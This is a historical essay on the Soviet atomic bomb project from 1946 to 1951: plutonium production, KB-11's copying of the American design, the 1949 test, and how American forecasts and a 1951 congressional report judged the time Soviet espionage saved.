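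Accounts differ on how long the reactor was shut down. Holloway said in his 2018 interview that it had to close for a year. Diakov says the repair took about three months and the reactor restarted on 26 March 1949, and Shamberg also dates the shutdown to January and the restart to the end of March. The shorter figure must be right. The reactor started less than fifteen months before the bomb test and ran, with interruptions, for about seven months before it closed, so a year's shutdown would not fit. Holloway may have been thinking of the whole troubled period from the summer of 1948 to the spring of 1949.

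The chemical separation plant began work in December 1948, using a process that Khlopin's Radium Institute had developed. The plant sent its radioactive liquid waste straight into the nearby Techa River. *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* puts the total at 78 million cubic metres by 1956, with most of the radioactivity released in 1950 and 1951, after the first bomb test.

The plant delivered its first concentrated plutonium in February 1949, and the neighbouring metal plant produced the first small piece of plutonium metal in mid-April. Shamberg dates this to 14 April and Diakov to 16 April. Beria, suspicious again, asked the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov how he could know that a piece of metal was really plutonium. Alexandrov told him to feel how warm it was. Beria said that someone could have heated it. Alexandrov suggested that he stay all night and see whether it cooled down,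 and Beria walked away.

By the beginning of August the metal plant had made the plutonium parts for the bomb.

### Why enriched uranium came too late

The government had planned a second bomb, a copy of the gun-type weapon dropped on Hiroshima. This bomb needed highly enriched uranium, and the Soviet project had unusually good information about how to make it. Fuchs had worked on gaseous diffusion in New York. The Smyth Report had a chapter on diffusion, and Shamberg credits the report with making it the main Soviet method, although Kikoin had been working on it since 1943. Hertz and other Germans were studying the same problem near the Black Sea.

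The plant still did not work on time. Its first sections started up in 1948, but machines broke down and the uranium gas decomposed inside them, so almost no highly enriched material came out. Kikoin invited some of the German specialists to look at the problem. They spent a couple of days in the plant and said they were astounded by its size and technical level, but they had no solution.

Beria then visited and told the managers that the country had given them everything they asked for, and that they had three months to finish. If they failed, he said, they should "prepare rusks", the dried bread that people took with them to prison. He also arranged for leading chemists to help, and their advice led to changes in the machinery and a new supply of dry air.

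According to Podvig's *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (2011), the plant began operating only in November 1949, three months after the plutonium bomb was tested. Even then its product was below weapon grade, and a second plant, which used a giant electromagnet, had to enrich it further. Holloway says the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The two dates are compatible, because Podvig's is for the plant and Holloway's is apparently for material fit for a bomb.

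The Soviet engineers did well compared with their British and French counterparts. Shamberg notes that after the United States only three countries mastered diffusion: the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1956 and France in 1967. British scientists had taken part in the wartime work, so inside knowledge did not guarantee Britain a quick plant either.

Holloway believes that the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun-type weapon if highly enriched uranium had been available earlier. The failure of enrichment therefore made Fuchs's report on implosion more valuable.

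### Which task made the bomb late

Kurchatov at first gave 1947 as the date for the bomb, and Beria had to write to Stalin that the project could not meet it. A government resolution of June 1946, published by Goncharov and colleagues, set new dates for the first tests: 1 January 1948 for the plutonium bomb and 1 June 1948 for the uranium bomb. Kurchatov and Khariton had proposed these dates themselves, together with Vannikov, Pervukhin and Pavel Zernov, the head of KB-11. The resolution dealt with the bombs and not the reactors, but the material for each bomb had to be made before its test, so the table uses the test dates as the latest possible dates for the steps in making it.

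| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental reactor | Before 1948 | 25 December 1946 |
| Production reactor starts | Before 1948 | 10 June 1948 |
| Separation plant starts | Before 1948 | December 1948 |
| First plutonium metal | Before 1948 | Mid-April 1949 |
| Plutonium parts for the bomb | Before 1948 | Early August 1949 |
| Test of the plutonium bomb | 1 January 1948 | 29 August 1949 |
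| Enrichment plant starts | Before June 1948 | November 1949, below weapon grade |
| Test of the uranium bomb | 1 June 1948 | Gun design never tested; a bomb with enriched uranium tested in 1951 |

The plutonium bomb was tested almost 20 months late. On the planned test date, the reactor that was to make the plutonium was still more than five months from starting, so no improvement in the bomb's design could have kept the test on schedule.

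The shutdown of early 1949 explains only a small part of the delay. It stopped the reactor for less than three months, and may have delayed the project by less than that, because the chemists were still getting their new plant to process uranium that had already left the reactor. Most of the delay came before the reactor started. The test followed more than fourteen months later, or about twelve not counting the shutdown. Even at the twelve-month pace, the plan to test a bomb on 1 January 1948 was already hopeless by the beginning of 1947. Kurchatov would have needed the production reactor running by then, and his small experimental one had first worked only about a week earlier.

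Until the end of 1946, the supply of uranium and graphite seems to have limited the project's progress, since the experimental reactor could not run without them. After that, the main obstacle was probably building Chelyabinsk-40. By the end of 1947, captured stocks and the mines had together supplied more uranium than the production reactor needed for its first load, although the refineries still had to turn it into metal.

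The last row of the plutonium route shows that the plutonium parts were ready less than a month before the test. Given that schedule, faster work on the rest of the bomb could have brought the test forward by a few weeks at most. Stolen information could have saved more time only by speeding up plutonium production or by preventing a design delay that would have continued after the plutonium was ready.

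Kurchatov did have stolen information about production. In July 1943 he reviewed 237 intelligence reports on the American work. By Shamberg's account, 29 of them dealt with graphite reactors, 55 with the chemistry of uranium, including how to make the pure metal, and 14 with plutonium and its neighbour neptunium. Only ten concerned a uranium bomb, so at that stage the spies were reporting more about materials than about weapons. But the Americans had not yet run a production reactor, so the reports could not include what their engineers later learned from operating one. The Smyth Report's sentence about poisoning warned of one danger in such a reactor, but the engineers at Chelyabinsk-40 had to deal with leaks and corrosion on their own.

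The information probably helped most with the choice of reactor. A heavy-water reactor needs less than a tenth as much uranium as a graphite one, which made it attractive to a country with so little uranium. In December 1945 the Special Committee set up a separate laboratory to develop one, but the laboratory's first experimental reactor was not ready until April 1949. If Kurchatov had not known that graphite worked for the Americans, he might have given heavy water priority and lost a year or more. That estimate is uncertain, because work on heavy-water reactors would have gone faster with first claim on people and money, and Kurchatov might have chosen graphite anyway. He could also have learned from the Smyth Report that graphite worked, so the spies do not deserve all the credit for any time this knowledge saved.

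Beyond that choice, there is little sign that knowing what the Americans had done sped up the Soviet project. The first American reactor started in Chicago on 2 December 1942, and the Trinity test followed a little over 31 months later. The Soviet project had excellent spies and a published guide, but it still took 32 months to get from its first reactor to its first test, the part of the work that needed the most construction. The country was in ruins, however, and the work might have taken longer without outside information.

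## 1946 to 1949: How Soviet designers used the stolen bomb design

The government ordered the plutonium centre in the Urals in December 1945. On 9 April 1946 the Council of Ministers turned a section of Laboratory No. 2 into a separate laboratory to design the plutonium bomb, called Design Bureau No. 11, or KB-11. Zernov, a deputy minister for transport machinery, was its head, and Khariton was its chief designer.

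Khariton had moved to the site, at Sarov, a week earlier. *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, Higgins's interview with Khariton at 89, describes a small armaments factory there and a disused monastery that had since been an orphanage and a prison camp. Secret police troops had already put barbed wire around the area. Stalin wanted the laboratory close to Moscow but at least 400 kilometres away, according to Shamberg, and Sarov was about that far. Soviet mapmakers then left the town off their maps.

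The government gave KB-11 detailed orders on 21 June 1946. *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1946), which uses "jet engine" as a code name for the bomb, allots the bureau three aircraft, up to 5,000 books, 5,000 dollars for foreign publications and a kilometre of silk cloth. It also allows construction to begin without approved plans or cost estimates. Experienced people were harder to provide. In 1947 only 36 of KB-11's 1,285 employees were researchers and only 86 were engineers or technicians, according to Chernyshev (2025), who works at the bureau's successor in Sarov.

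### The decision to copy

Soviet physicists had started on a bomb design of their own by 1945. Khariton told Higgins that the few who had seen the stolen papers argued over whether to put their own design aside. The American explosions settled the argument because they showed that the stolen design worked. According to Goncharov and colleagues, the project's leaders decided in 1946 to copy both the American plutonium bomb and the uranium bomb as closely as possible.

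Khariton explained the decision to Holloway by saying, "We were under pressure to do it quickly," Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In a later article that Shamberg quotes, Khariton and Smirnov also stressed the scientists' responsibility for making the first test succeed. They wrote that any other decision would have been "intolerable and simply flippant" when relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were so tense.

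Saving time was a stronger reason to copy the American design in 1946 than it now appears. Soviet leaders then expected to have plutonium in time for a test on 1 January 1948, which gave the designers only about eighteen months. Delays in plutonium production later gave them more time, but it remained just as important to be sure the bomb would work, because plutonium was so scarce that a failed test would have been a serious loss. Copying also made a failure easier to explain, since the fault would almost certainly lie in Soviet materials or workmanship rather than the basic design.

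Accounts differ on who made the decision. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov made it. The physicist Boris Altshuler, whose father Lev worked at KB-11, says that Beria did, because he understood better than anyone what Stalin would do to him if the test failed. Shamberg adds that Stalin and his aides did not believe Soviet scientists could produce an original design. Kurchatov, Khariton and Beria probably all wanted the same thing for different reasons, but the two scientists could hardly have overruled Beria if they had disagreed with him.

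Altshuler calls the first Soviet bomb an exact copy of the Nagasaki bomb. Holloway thinks it probably was not, because making an exact copy costs more than following the same design. Shamberg says the stolen information described the nuclear charge but not how to detonate it, so KB-11 had to work that out.

The Soviet government trusted the copied design enough to order production nearly six months before the first test. In March 1949, according to Chernyshev, it told KB-11's assembly plant to make 20 bombs a year.

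### Ordering parts before the laboratories were open

The June 1946 resolution gave KB-11 ten days to write specifications for the two bombs and about a year to design their main components. Khariton signed a specification on 1 July, the deadline, though Chernyshev says it was very general.

The government gave work to other organizations before KB-11 had finished designing the bomb. One institute had to design the casing by October 1946, and another had until January 1947 to produce a device that would respond to the bomb's altitude. KB-11's first laboratories were due to open only between September and December 1946.

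This schedule would have been very risky for an original design. Engineers usually have to decide on a machine's parts before they can order them, and later changes force suppliers to start again. Khariton already had a description of a complete bomb, so he could divide up the work at the beginning. Goncharov and colleagues credit the intelligence with making the short deadlines and the parallel work possible.

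KB-11 still missed the deadlines. Its laboratories began work only in the spring of 1947. In a new decree in February 1948, the government admitted that the main components were unfinished and blamed the novelty of the work and unforeseen scientific and engineering difficulties. It gave the designers until 1 March 1949 to present the plutonium bomb. Shamberg writes that they had solved all the design problems by January 1949 and then ran a large programme of tests until August.

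Those last seven months affect any estimate of how much time the stolen design saved. If KB-11 needed all of them for testing, it had no time to spare when the plutonium parts arrived in August. If it could have tested faster, the designers could have finished later without delaying the explosion. The histories do not settle which was true.

### Designers who did not know they were copying

As he had during the war, Kurchatov let only a few people see the stolen papers. Boris Altshuler writes that at KB-11 only Khariton, Zeldovich and probably Khariton's deputy, Kirill Shchelkin, knew that any intelligence existed. Khariton did not know who had supplied it. He first heard of Fuchs when the British arrested him in 1950.

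Khariton gave the other designers general instructions, and they had to justify their own choices about the parts they worked on. Khariton and some of these designers still believed there was a second Soviet group, as Kurchatov's colleagues had during the war. He told Higgins that he and the others "all lived in our own secret world" and assumed that people they had never met would replace them if they failed.

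Shamberg repeats a story from Khariton and Smirnov about how far the secrecy could go. In August 1953, just before the test of the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, a manager in KB-11's design department complained about secrecy while leaning on the bomb. Malenkov, by then prime minister, had announced that the country had a hydrogen weapon. The manager assumed that another laboratory had built it and wondered where that laboratory was.

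Secrecy made it harder for the designers to understand their own project. Lev Altshuler asked Khariton why they were building a worse bomb than they could design, and never got a clear answer. He and his colleagues also couldn't point out mistakes in the stolen papers, because they had never seen them.

But keeping them uninformed also made them better at checking the papers. Physicists who know what answer to expect may stop looking for errors once they reach it. When physicists who had never seen the American figure calculated the same one, Khariton had good reason to trust both them and the figure.

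### What the stolen design left to do

"We had sketches, but we did not have all the calculations," Khariton told Higgins. He said Soviet scientists had to repeat all the American work to make sure it was not disinformation.

The designers would have needed most of these calculations even if they had fully trusted the stolen design. A drawing specifies a part but doesn't show how much error in it the bomb will tolerate. Soviet factories were bound to make parts that differed slightly from the American ones, and only someone who understood the theory could tell which differences mattered.

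Chernyshev writes that KB-11 used more than 100 tonnes of explosives in developing the first bomb, in hundreds of small experiments and dozens of large ones. It also had to develop new instruments with the Institute of Chemical Physics. The designers settled on the amount of plutonium in July 1948, after finishing their own experiments. Factories under the aircraft, armaments, communications and other ministries then had to learn to make components that nobody in the country had made before.

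The project also needed far more scientists than the country had. At the end of 1945 the main physics institutes employed just over 340 physicists, about 140 of whom worked on nuclear problems. The government set up special faculties at leading universities, and by 1949 they were producing 760 graduates a year for the First Chief Directorate. A few senior physicists could learn what to teach from the stolen papers, but students still needed years of training.

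Vyacheslav Trubnikov, a senior Russian intelligence official, made a similar point in The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*, saying that an atomic bomb was too complex for someone to copy just by looking at it. This was generous of him, since other intelligence officers were claiming most of the credit for the bomb. Khariton and Smirnov reject those officers' claim in *The Khariton version*.

Chernyshev considers intelligence paramount from 1941 to 1945 and the Soviet Union's own efforts more important from 1946 to 1949. This fairly describes where the labour went, but it is misleading about when the intelligence was useful. Soviet agents delivered the description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and KB-11 used it mainly after 1946, when the bureau had a laboratory and a schedule built around that description.

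Khariton thought the stolen information had brought the first test forward "by two or three years". His opinion carries weight because he had reason to play down the spies' contribution and was angry at their boasts. He was probably including the information's help with producing plutonium, since he also said that it had accelerated the whole programme. If he meant the bomb design alone, his estimate implies that KB-11 would have needed four and a half years or more without it, roughly twice the two and a half it took.

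### A stolen design that led nowhere

The early Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb shows what could happen when spies delivered a design that nobody had tested.

In 1945 Fuchs also passed information about American research into a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. In 1946 the government asked Zeldovich and his colleagues to develop a design that matched the intelligence, according to Altshuler. They ran into serious difficulties. After more material arrived from Fuchs in 1948, the government created a second group, under the physicist Igor Tamm, to help Zeldovich's. Holloway says that Zeldovich's group received the new intelligence but Tamm's did not.

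Within a few months Andrei Sakharov, a young member of Tamm's group, proposed a different design. It became the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, the one the manager had been leaning on in 1953. The Americans found that the scheme Zeldovich had been following was a dead end and abandoned it in 1950. Khariton told Higgins, "They gave us information but they did not realise it was all wrong."

Fuchs was equally honest in his reports on the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb, and some Soviet physicists read both. The Americans had already tested the atomic bomb he described, but the hydrogen bomb design existed only on paper.

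The comparison is somewhat unfair to the spies, because the hydrogen bomb was a harder problem and Sakharov was exceptionally gifted. Sakharov also spent his first two months studying Zeldovich's calculations, which gave him something to react against.

### The bomb they designed themselves

The Soviet designers never entirely gave up their own atomic bomb. Khariton and Smirnov, whom Shamberg quotes, wrote that copying the American bomb had slowed work on an original and more efficient design. Experiments on that design started in the spring of 1948. Lev Altshuler, Zeldovich, Evgeny Zababakhin and K. K. Krupnikov then wrote a report showing that it would be better than the American one. Boris Altshuler dates the report to 1948 and Shamberg to 1949, but either date is before or close to the first test.

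KB-11 tested the new bomb on 24 September 1951. It was smaller than the first but exploded with the force of about 38,000 tons of TNT, according to *Joe 2/RDS-2*. Altshuler puts the first bomb at 22,000 tons. The museum at Sarov now displays the two side by side.

The second bomb is the best evidence that Khariton's team could design a bomb without an American model. Only Zeldovich, one of the four men who wrote the report, is known to have seen the intelligence. The designers had the main ideas for a better bomb while they were still building the copy, so they were not just correcting faults that the first test had exposed.

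One might take the two years between the tests as the time that the stolen design saved, but the dates do not prove this. If KB-11 had given its own design full attention from 1946, it might well have finished before 1951. Shortage of plutonium may also have delayed the second test, since Khariton suggested to Higgins that the country had no bombs at all between the two explosions. (Shamberg says KB-11 made several copies of the first bomb in 1950 but stored them in pieces, so perhaps Khariton meant that none was ready for use.)

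The designers had learned a great deal from building the first bomb. They had set up laboratories, developed instruments and trained staff, and in 1949 they saw that their calculations led to a bomb that exploded. They had also learned from Fuchs, whether or not they knew it. Lev Altshuler had never heard of the stolen model, but the bomb he worked on at KB-11 followed the American design, so his improvements started from it. Without that model, he and his colleagues might have needed longer to build even the first, less efficient bomb.

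### Beria and the test of 29 August 1949

Beria did not understand physics and could not judge his scientists or his spies directly, so he used each to check the other. The scientists recalculated what the spies had sent, and he compared the scientists' proposals with the American design.

Beria also had the scientists watched. Each nuclear plant had a secret police officer titled Beria's representative. At a banquet in the Urals, one of these officers told Khariton, "if only you knew how many letters I get about you", but said he did not believe any of the denunciations. Khariton was an easy target because he was Jewish, had studied at Cambridge, and had a mother living in Jerusalem. When party officials came to investigate Lev Altshuler, who had defended genetics against the official line, Khariton appealed to Beria. Beria asked whether he really needed Altshuler. Khariton said yes, and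 the officials left Altshuler alone, according to Holloway.

The scientists told a story that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the test failed, with execution for the leaders and prison for the rest, and that he used the same list to hand out medals after the test succeeded. Shamberg cites Khariton and Smirnov for the story, which they attributed to veterans of the project. Holloway does not believe it because nobody has found the list, but he thinks it shows how the scientists saw their own position.

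The test site was a dry plain about 170 kilometres west of Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Builders had put up houses, a railway bridge and an industrial building around the tower that held the bomb, and the army had parked tanks and 53 aircraft there. Biologists had more than 1,500 animals at the site to study. Instruments across the site would record the blast, heat and radiation, so Beria would not have to rely on the designers' word for how well the bomb worked.

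Beria arrived on 26 August. The bomb exploded at seven in the morning on the 29th. Beria embraced and kissed Kurchatov and told him it would have been a great misfortune if the bomb had not worked.

Beria then went back to checking. According to Shamberg, he asked Meshcheryakov, who had observed the American tests, whether this explosion looked the same, and also asked, "We did not make a blunder? Kurchatov is not bluffing?" He telephoned Stalin only after Meshcheryakov had reassured him. In their written report the next day, Beria and Kurchatov put the explosion at no less than 10,000 tons of TNT, less than half the figure Russian historians now give.

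## 1945 to 1951: American forecasts and the first official estimate of what the spies had saved

On 23 September 1949, less than a month after the Soviet test, President Truman announced that the United States had evidence of it. The Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and government scientists had worked together to detect it (Burr, 2009). On 24 August, five days before the explosion, CIA analysts had again given mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

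A few months later the British arrested Fuchs, whose spying was a possible explanation for the forecasters' error. Whether it was the right explanation depends on what they had assumed, and those assumptions went back to a dispute that began soon after Hiroshima.

### Was there only one secret?

The Atomic Scientists of Chicago, who said in 1945 that the greatest secret was already out, also forecast, according to Time, that other countries should be able to produce bombs in two to five years. They based this on the three years they had taken to get from the laboratory to the battlefield. Truman made the same argument more vaguely to Congress that October, saying scientists agreed almost unanimously that the essential theory was widely known and that foreign researchers could catch up with it "in time".

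In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1950) tried to explain why knowing that a bomb was possible should help so much. He compared scientists to codebreakers, for whom the most important information is that a message is not gibberish. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer, he wrote, is "already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". Wiener concluded that the one secret the Americans might have kept was that a bomb was possible, and that they had given it away to every potential enemy. He thought scientists anywhere in the world would then need only a few years to build one. He also mocked the "touching belief" that only Americans had know-how, pointing out that their project had relied on foreigners such as Bohr, Szilard and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi.

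Wiener's book came out after the Soviet test, so "a few years" was no longer a risky prediction. His fifty per cent also applies only to finding the answer, which was a small part of the expense. Groves gave the Senate figures in 1945 showing that research took about $45 million of the $545 million spent on the diffusion plant, and about $33 million of the $350 million for the electromagnetic plant. Even if knowing that the bomb worked had halved the cost of research, it would have saved less than a twentieth of the cost of either plant. It might have saved a larger share of the time, because engineers can't build a plant until someone has decided what kind to build.

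### Groves on what a rival would have to reinvent

Groves argued the opposite in his testimony to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) on 29 November. He agreed with the scientists about the physics, and thought another country could catch up on it in about two years if it made a serious effort. But he thought the factories would take much longer. DuPont, which built Hanford, had used more than 10,000 subcontractors. At least half of them had needed special know-how, some of which had taken American industry over 18 months to learn. A pilot plant had been of little help to the builders of Hanford. At the electromagnetic plant, individual parts of the process had worked well before the whole did, and the best managers and advisers Groves could find had needed many months to make it run properly.

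Groves also thought this kind of knowledge was hard to pass on. He told the senators that someone could reveal the secret recipe for a brand of bitters in half an hour, but nobody could explain how to run such a plant in that time. The same should apply to spies, and the Soviet intelligence officer Barkovsky later said much the same.

Groves came close to the scientists' view on one point. When a senator asked what the bomb had required besides science and engineering, Groves mentioned the decisions about which route to take, but added that these were "probably not so important now" because people knew the Americans had succeeded.

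Groves estimated that a country working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb, and probably 20. With a great deal of help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland, which made precision machinery, it would need five to seven. Senator Brien McMahon, the chairman, asked whether this was a guess. Groves said it was, though nobody had a better basis for guessing. He added that it might really take 40 or 50 years. Some people who knew these countries had told him that they would never succeed, because nobody under such a system would have the courage to make the necessary mistakes.

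He also told the committee he had no information that any other country was pursuing the bomb anywhere near as vigorously as the United States. Stalin had started his crash programme three months earlier, and Beria had reported to him on the questioning of Bohr the day before the testimony.

Groves thought the world had at least five to seven years to settle its problems before countries could start dropping atomic bombs on each other, so he considered a secret worth keeping even if it only delayed a rival.

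### The forecasts and their assumptions

Most of the forecasts in the table come from Gordin. The CIA's earlier ones come from *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) by Steury, who works on the agency's history staff. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast for a Soviet or other foreign bomb | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves | 3 years for the science; 5 for the industrial problems, or 7 to 10 at a peacetime pace | Efficient administration and help from German scientists |
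| October 1945 | Groves | 5 to 20 years | A great power with "no particular ideas"; the date depends on its effort and how far it gives up secrecy |
| October 1945 | Atomic Scientists of Chicago | 2 to 5 years | The Smyth Report shows which roads to follow |
| October 1945 | Szilard | About 6 years | Competent Soviet physicists, according to Gordin |
| November 1945 | Groves | 15 to 20 years, or 5 to 7 with help | Complete secrecy, or open foreign assistance |
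| 1946 | Bethe and Seitz | About 5 years, or 1951 | Each country's motives, scientists, industry and uranium |
| October 1946 | CIA analysts | Between 1950 and 1953 | American experience and estimates of Soviet industry |
| December 1947 | CIA analysts | Almost certainly not before 1951; doubtful before 1953 | Little uranium, and effective export controls |
| September 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest; mid-1953 most probable | American, British and Canadian experience, and known uranium |

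The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz published their forecast in a book of essays about the bomb. They considered France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland as well as the Soviet Union. Time's *World War III Preview* summed up their view that almost any industrial country could start producing bombs in about five years without stealing anything, because there was no essential secret.

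In the table, only the Chicago scientists' range includes the correct date, though a range of 1947 to 1950 was fairly easy to get right. Groves's three answers differ partly because he was answering different questions. He expected a country working in secret to take much longer because it could not openly buy Swiss machine tools.

Gordin points out that forecasters seldom explained whether having the bomb meant understanding how to make one, running a reactor, testing a bomb or building up a stockpile. Many also kept saying "five years" as the years passed. Both dates in the CIA's 1948 forecast fit this habit, because mid-1950 is five years after the first American explosions and mid-1953 is five years after the forecast itself.

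### Why people with more secret information did worse

Gordin notes that the people who knew the most secrets tended to give the latest dates for a Soviet bomb. Oppenheimer wrote in April 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have one "for a long time to come", which he later admitted was a bad guess. Arthur Compton, who had directed the wartime laboratory in Chicago, said the same year that it would take until at least 1952 and that he would not be surprised if it took until 1970.

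Gordin's explanation is convincing for Groves. Groves knew, as most commentators did not, that he had secured nearly all the world's known uranium. When a senator asked about raw materials at the 1945 hearing, Groves refused to answer in public. He also knew better than anyone how much trouble the factories had been. Getting ore and building factories did delay the Soviet project, but Groves had not allowed for Stalin's methods. Physicists such as Szilard thought mainly about the physics and gave these obstacles too little weight, which is partly why their forecasts came closer to the right date.

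The pattern is less clear for the others. Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos and knew many secrets, yet he gave one of the earlier dates. Oppenheimer had known much the same secrets, but his forecast was much less accurate.

The CIA's mistake is easier to trace. Its estimates came from the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), whose nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. They had almost no information from inside the Soviet Union, so they relied on what they could measure, above all uranium. In its 1948 memorandum to Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the agency admitted it still had to project from American, British and Canadian experience. It had also heard that the highest Soviet authority was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947.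 This was probably true, because the project was then far behind its plan for a test on 1 January 1948. But it can only have encouraged the analysts to expect a late date.

ORE also had good evidence that the Soviet project was larger than its analysts thought. From December 1946, a chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, when the United States produced three to five tons a year. Such calcium could be used to make uranium metal, and there was no other plausible use for so much of it. In mid-1947 a source at the plant supplied shipping papers for three rail cars bound for Elektrostal, where Riehl was working. By Steury's account, the monthly shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts trusted prewar geological surveys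 more than the source inside the plant, and decided that the Soviet Union did not have the ore for a programme of that size.

In June 1947 ORE also worked out a worst case. It assumed that the Soviet Union had just started a small reactor like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942, and would then progress as fast as the Americans had. This gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a bomb. The Americans had taken a little over 31 months from that reactor to the Trinity test. If the analysts had known that Kurchatov's reactor started on 25 December 1946 and added the same interval, they would have got early August 1949, about three weeks before the real test. Their method was good, but they had the wrong starting date and did not believe that the Soviet project could match the American pace.

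By the summer of 1949 American analysts had better information, but it pointed to the wrong type of reactor. A State Department note on the estimate of 1 July called it the first in which reliable intelligence supported what had been "educated guesses". It reported definite proof of a large programme to make heavy water, but not even a low-grade rumour of graphite pure enough for a reactor. The analysts reasoned that if the Soviet Union was relying on heavy water alone, it could not have a bomb before mid-1951, but they did not rule out a graphite reactor and kept mid-1950 as the earliest date. A graphite reactor had already been running in the Urals for a year, apart from stoppages for repairs, and had made plutonium for the bomb.

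The same note put Soviet uranium production at no more than 850 tons of oxide a year and predicted that the deposits in Saxony, East Germany, would run out in about a year. The mines under Soviet control actually produced well over 1,000 tonnes of uranium in 1949, and those in East Germany were still operating two years later.

### The spies whom the forecasters left out

None of these forecasts made an explicit allowance for espionage. Gordin explains that most forecasters did not know how far Soviet agents had penetrated the Manhattan Project, and that Groves, who knew the most about it, seems not to have considered it. But newspaper readers had some warning. In early 1946 the British arrested Allan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked on the atomic project in Canada. In February 1947 The New York Times reported that Bernard Baruch, formerly the chief American negotiator on atomic energy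 at the United Nations, believed the Soviet Union had obtained secrets. Soviet delegates to the UN had used phrases and asked questions that he thought could only have come from inside information.

The CIA's analysts thought the shortage of high-grade ore cancelled out any advantage the Soviet Union might have gained from espionage. According to Steury, they still believed in July 1950 that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project, although Fuchs had by then confessed and gone to prison. They were right that stolen papers could not replace uranium. But they had just badly misjudged how much uranium there was, so they could no longer use its scarcity to dismiss the value of espionage.

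### Eighteen months "as a minimum"

In April 1951 Congress published an estimate that gave the spies much more credit. McMahon, who had made Groves admit that his forecast was a guess, now chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the atomic programme, and had asked its staff to assess the damage. Their report, *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), deals mainly with Fuchs, May, Greenglass and Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had worked on reactors in Canada. The staff found it reasonable to conclude that the four together had advanced the Soviet programme by "18 months as a minimum".

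They argued that the Americans had built three uranium enrichment plants, each using a different process, because they did not know which would work best. Diffusion, the process Fuchs had worked on in New York, had proved far superior, so the Soviet Union could avoid many mistakes and expensive false leads. It had also received Los Alamos's hard-won solutions to the weapon problems, and might have received similar help with reactors from Pontecorvo and May.

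The staff also wrote that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned from spies by the end of 1945, the American project would "today be at least 18 months ahead" of where it was.

This is weaker support than it seems, because the staff showed no calculation for either figure. The comparison is also imperfect because American leaders early in the war did not know whether a bomb could work or which processes would succeed, whereas Soviet leaders learned from Hiroshima that the bomb worked and could read about the successful processes in the Smyth Report. An estimate of what the stolen information would have been worth to the Americans in 1942 therefore includes gains that the Soviet Union did not owe to its spies.

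The staff were also estimating how far the whole programme had advanced by 1951, not when the first bomb would otherwise have been ready. They worried about how many bombs the Soviet Union could use if war came, so they were right to dwell on enrichment, since a country with both enriched uranium and plutonium can build up a stockpile faster. But the first Soviet bomb contained plutonium, and the enrichment plant began working only after the test of August 1949, so what Fuchs told Moscow about diffusion did not bring that test forward.

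Pontecorvo is a weaker part of their case. He disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in September 1950, more than a year after the first test. The staff admitted that he might not have betrayed anything before then, but ranked him second only to Fuchs because the Soviet Union now had everything he knew. That made sense for future Soviet reactors, but he could have helped with the first bomb only if he had already been spying. To support the possibility that he had, the staff argued that the Soviet Union would have had a large gap in its knowledge of reactors without an informant or independent work, and noted that it certainly had reactors now. But Soviet engineers could have filled the gap themselves, with help from the Smyth Report and other agents.

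They treated May similarly. He had confessed to giving Soviet officers uranium samples and a written report, but claimed that most of the information was about to be published anyway. The staff replied that he had known far more than anyone had published even by 1951, and thought it prudent to assume that he had passed on nearly all of it. This was a reasonable security precaution, but an estimate that counts everything a spy could have revealed will tend to be too high.

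Other errors pushed the estimate down. The staff left out Hall, who had described the plutonium bomb, and Cairncross, who had passed on the British report in 1941. They also did not know how much intelligence on the American work Kurchatov had received by 1943. The two kinds of error may roughly cancel out, but nobody could have known that in 1951.

The committee also had its own reputation to consider. Its foreword stressed that no successful atomic espionage against the United States was known to have taken place since mid-1946, when Congress passed the law that created the committee and put civilians in charge of the programme. Severe damage before then reflected badly on the Army's wartime security, not on the committee. But the staff did not exaggerate everything. They judged Greenglass the least effective of the four, weeks after a New York jury convicted Julius and Ethel Rosenberg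 of conspiring with him and others.

### What the surprise of 1949 can measure

It is tempting to read the time saved by the spies directly from the forecasts. American experts had left espionage out and expected the bomb in 1953, the Soviet Union had spies and tested one in 1949, so the spies must have saved about four years. But this works only if the experts were right about everything else:

surprise = time saved by espionage + the forecaster's other errors.

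The CIA's most probable date was about 46 months too late. If the spies saved 18 months, other errors account for the remaining 28. The CIA's earliest date was only about ten months too late, while Groves's forecast for a country working in secret was too late by at least 11 years. The spies cannot have saved all these different amounts of time, so most of the variation must come from the forecasters.

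Groves's testimony gives another reason to doubt that espionage explains his mistake. He thought that even a country with open American help, including exact designs, specifications and metallurgical processes, would need at least five years. Soviet agents supplied only part of that information, yet the Soviet Union took less than four years from the date of his testimony. If he had known about every spy and allowed for them generously, he would still have predicted too late a date.

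The CIA's errors about uranium and the reactor also had nothing to do with Fuchs. Its 1947 worst-case forecast was almost exactly right, but the spies may still have made a difference, since the war-ruined Soviet Union might not have matched the American pace without them.

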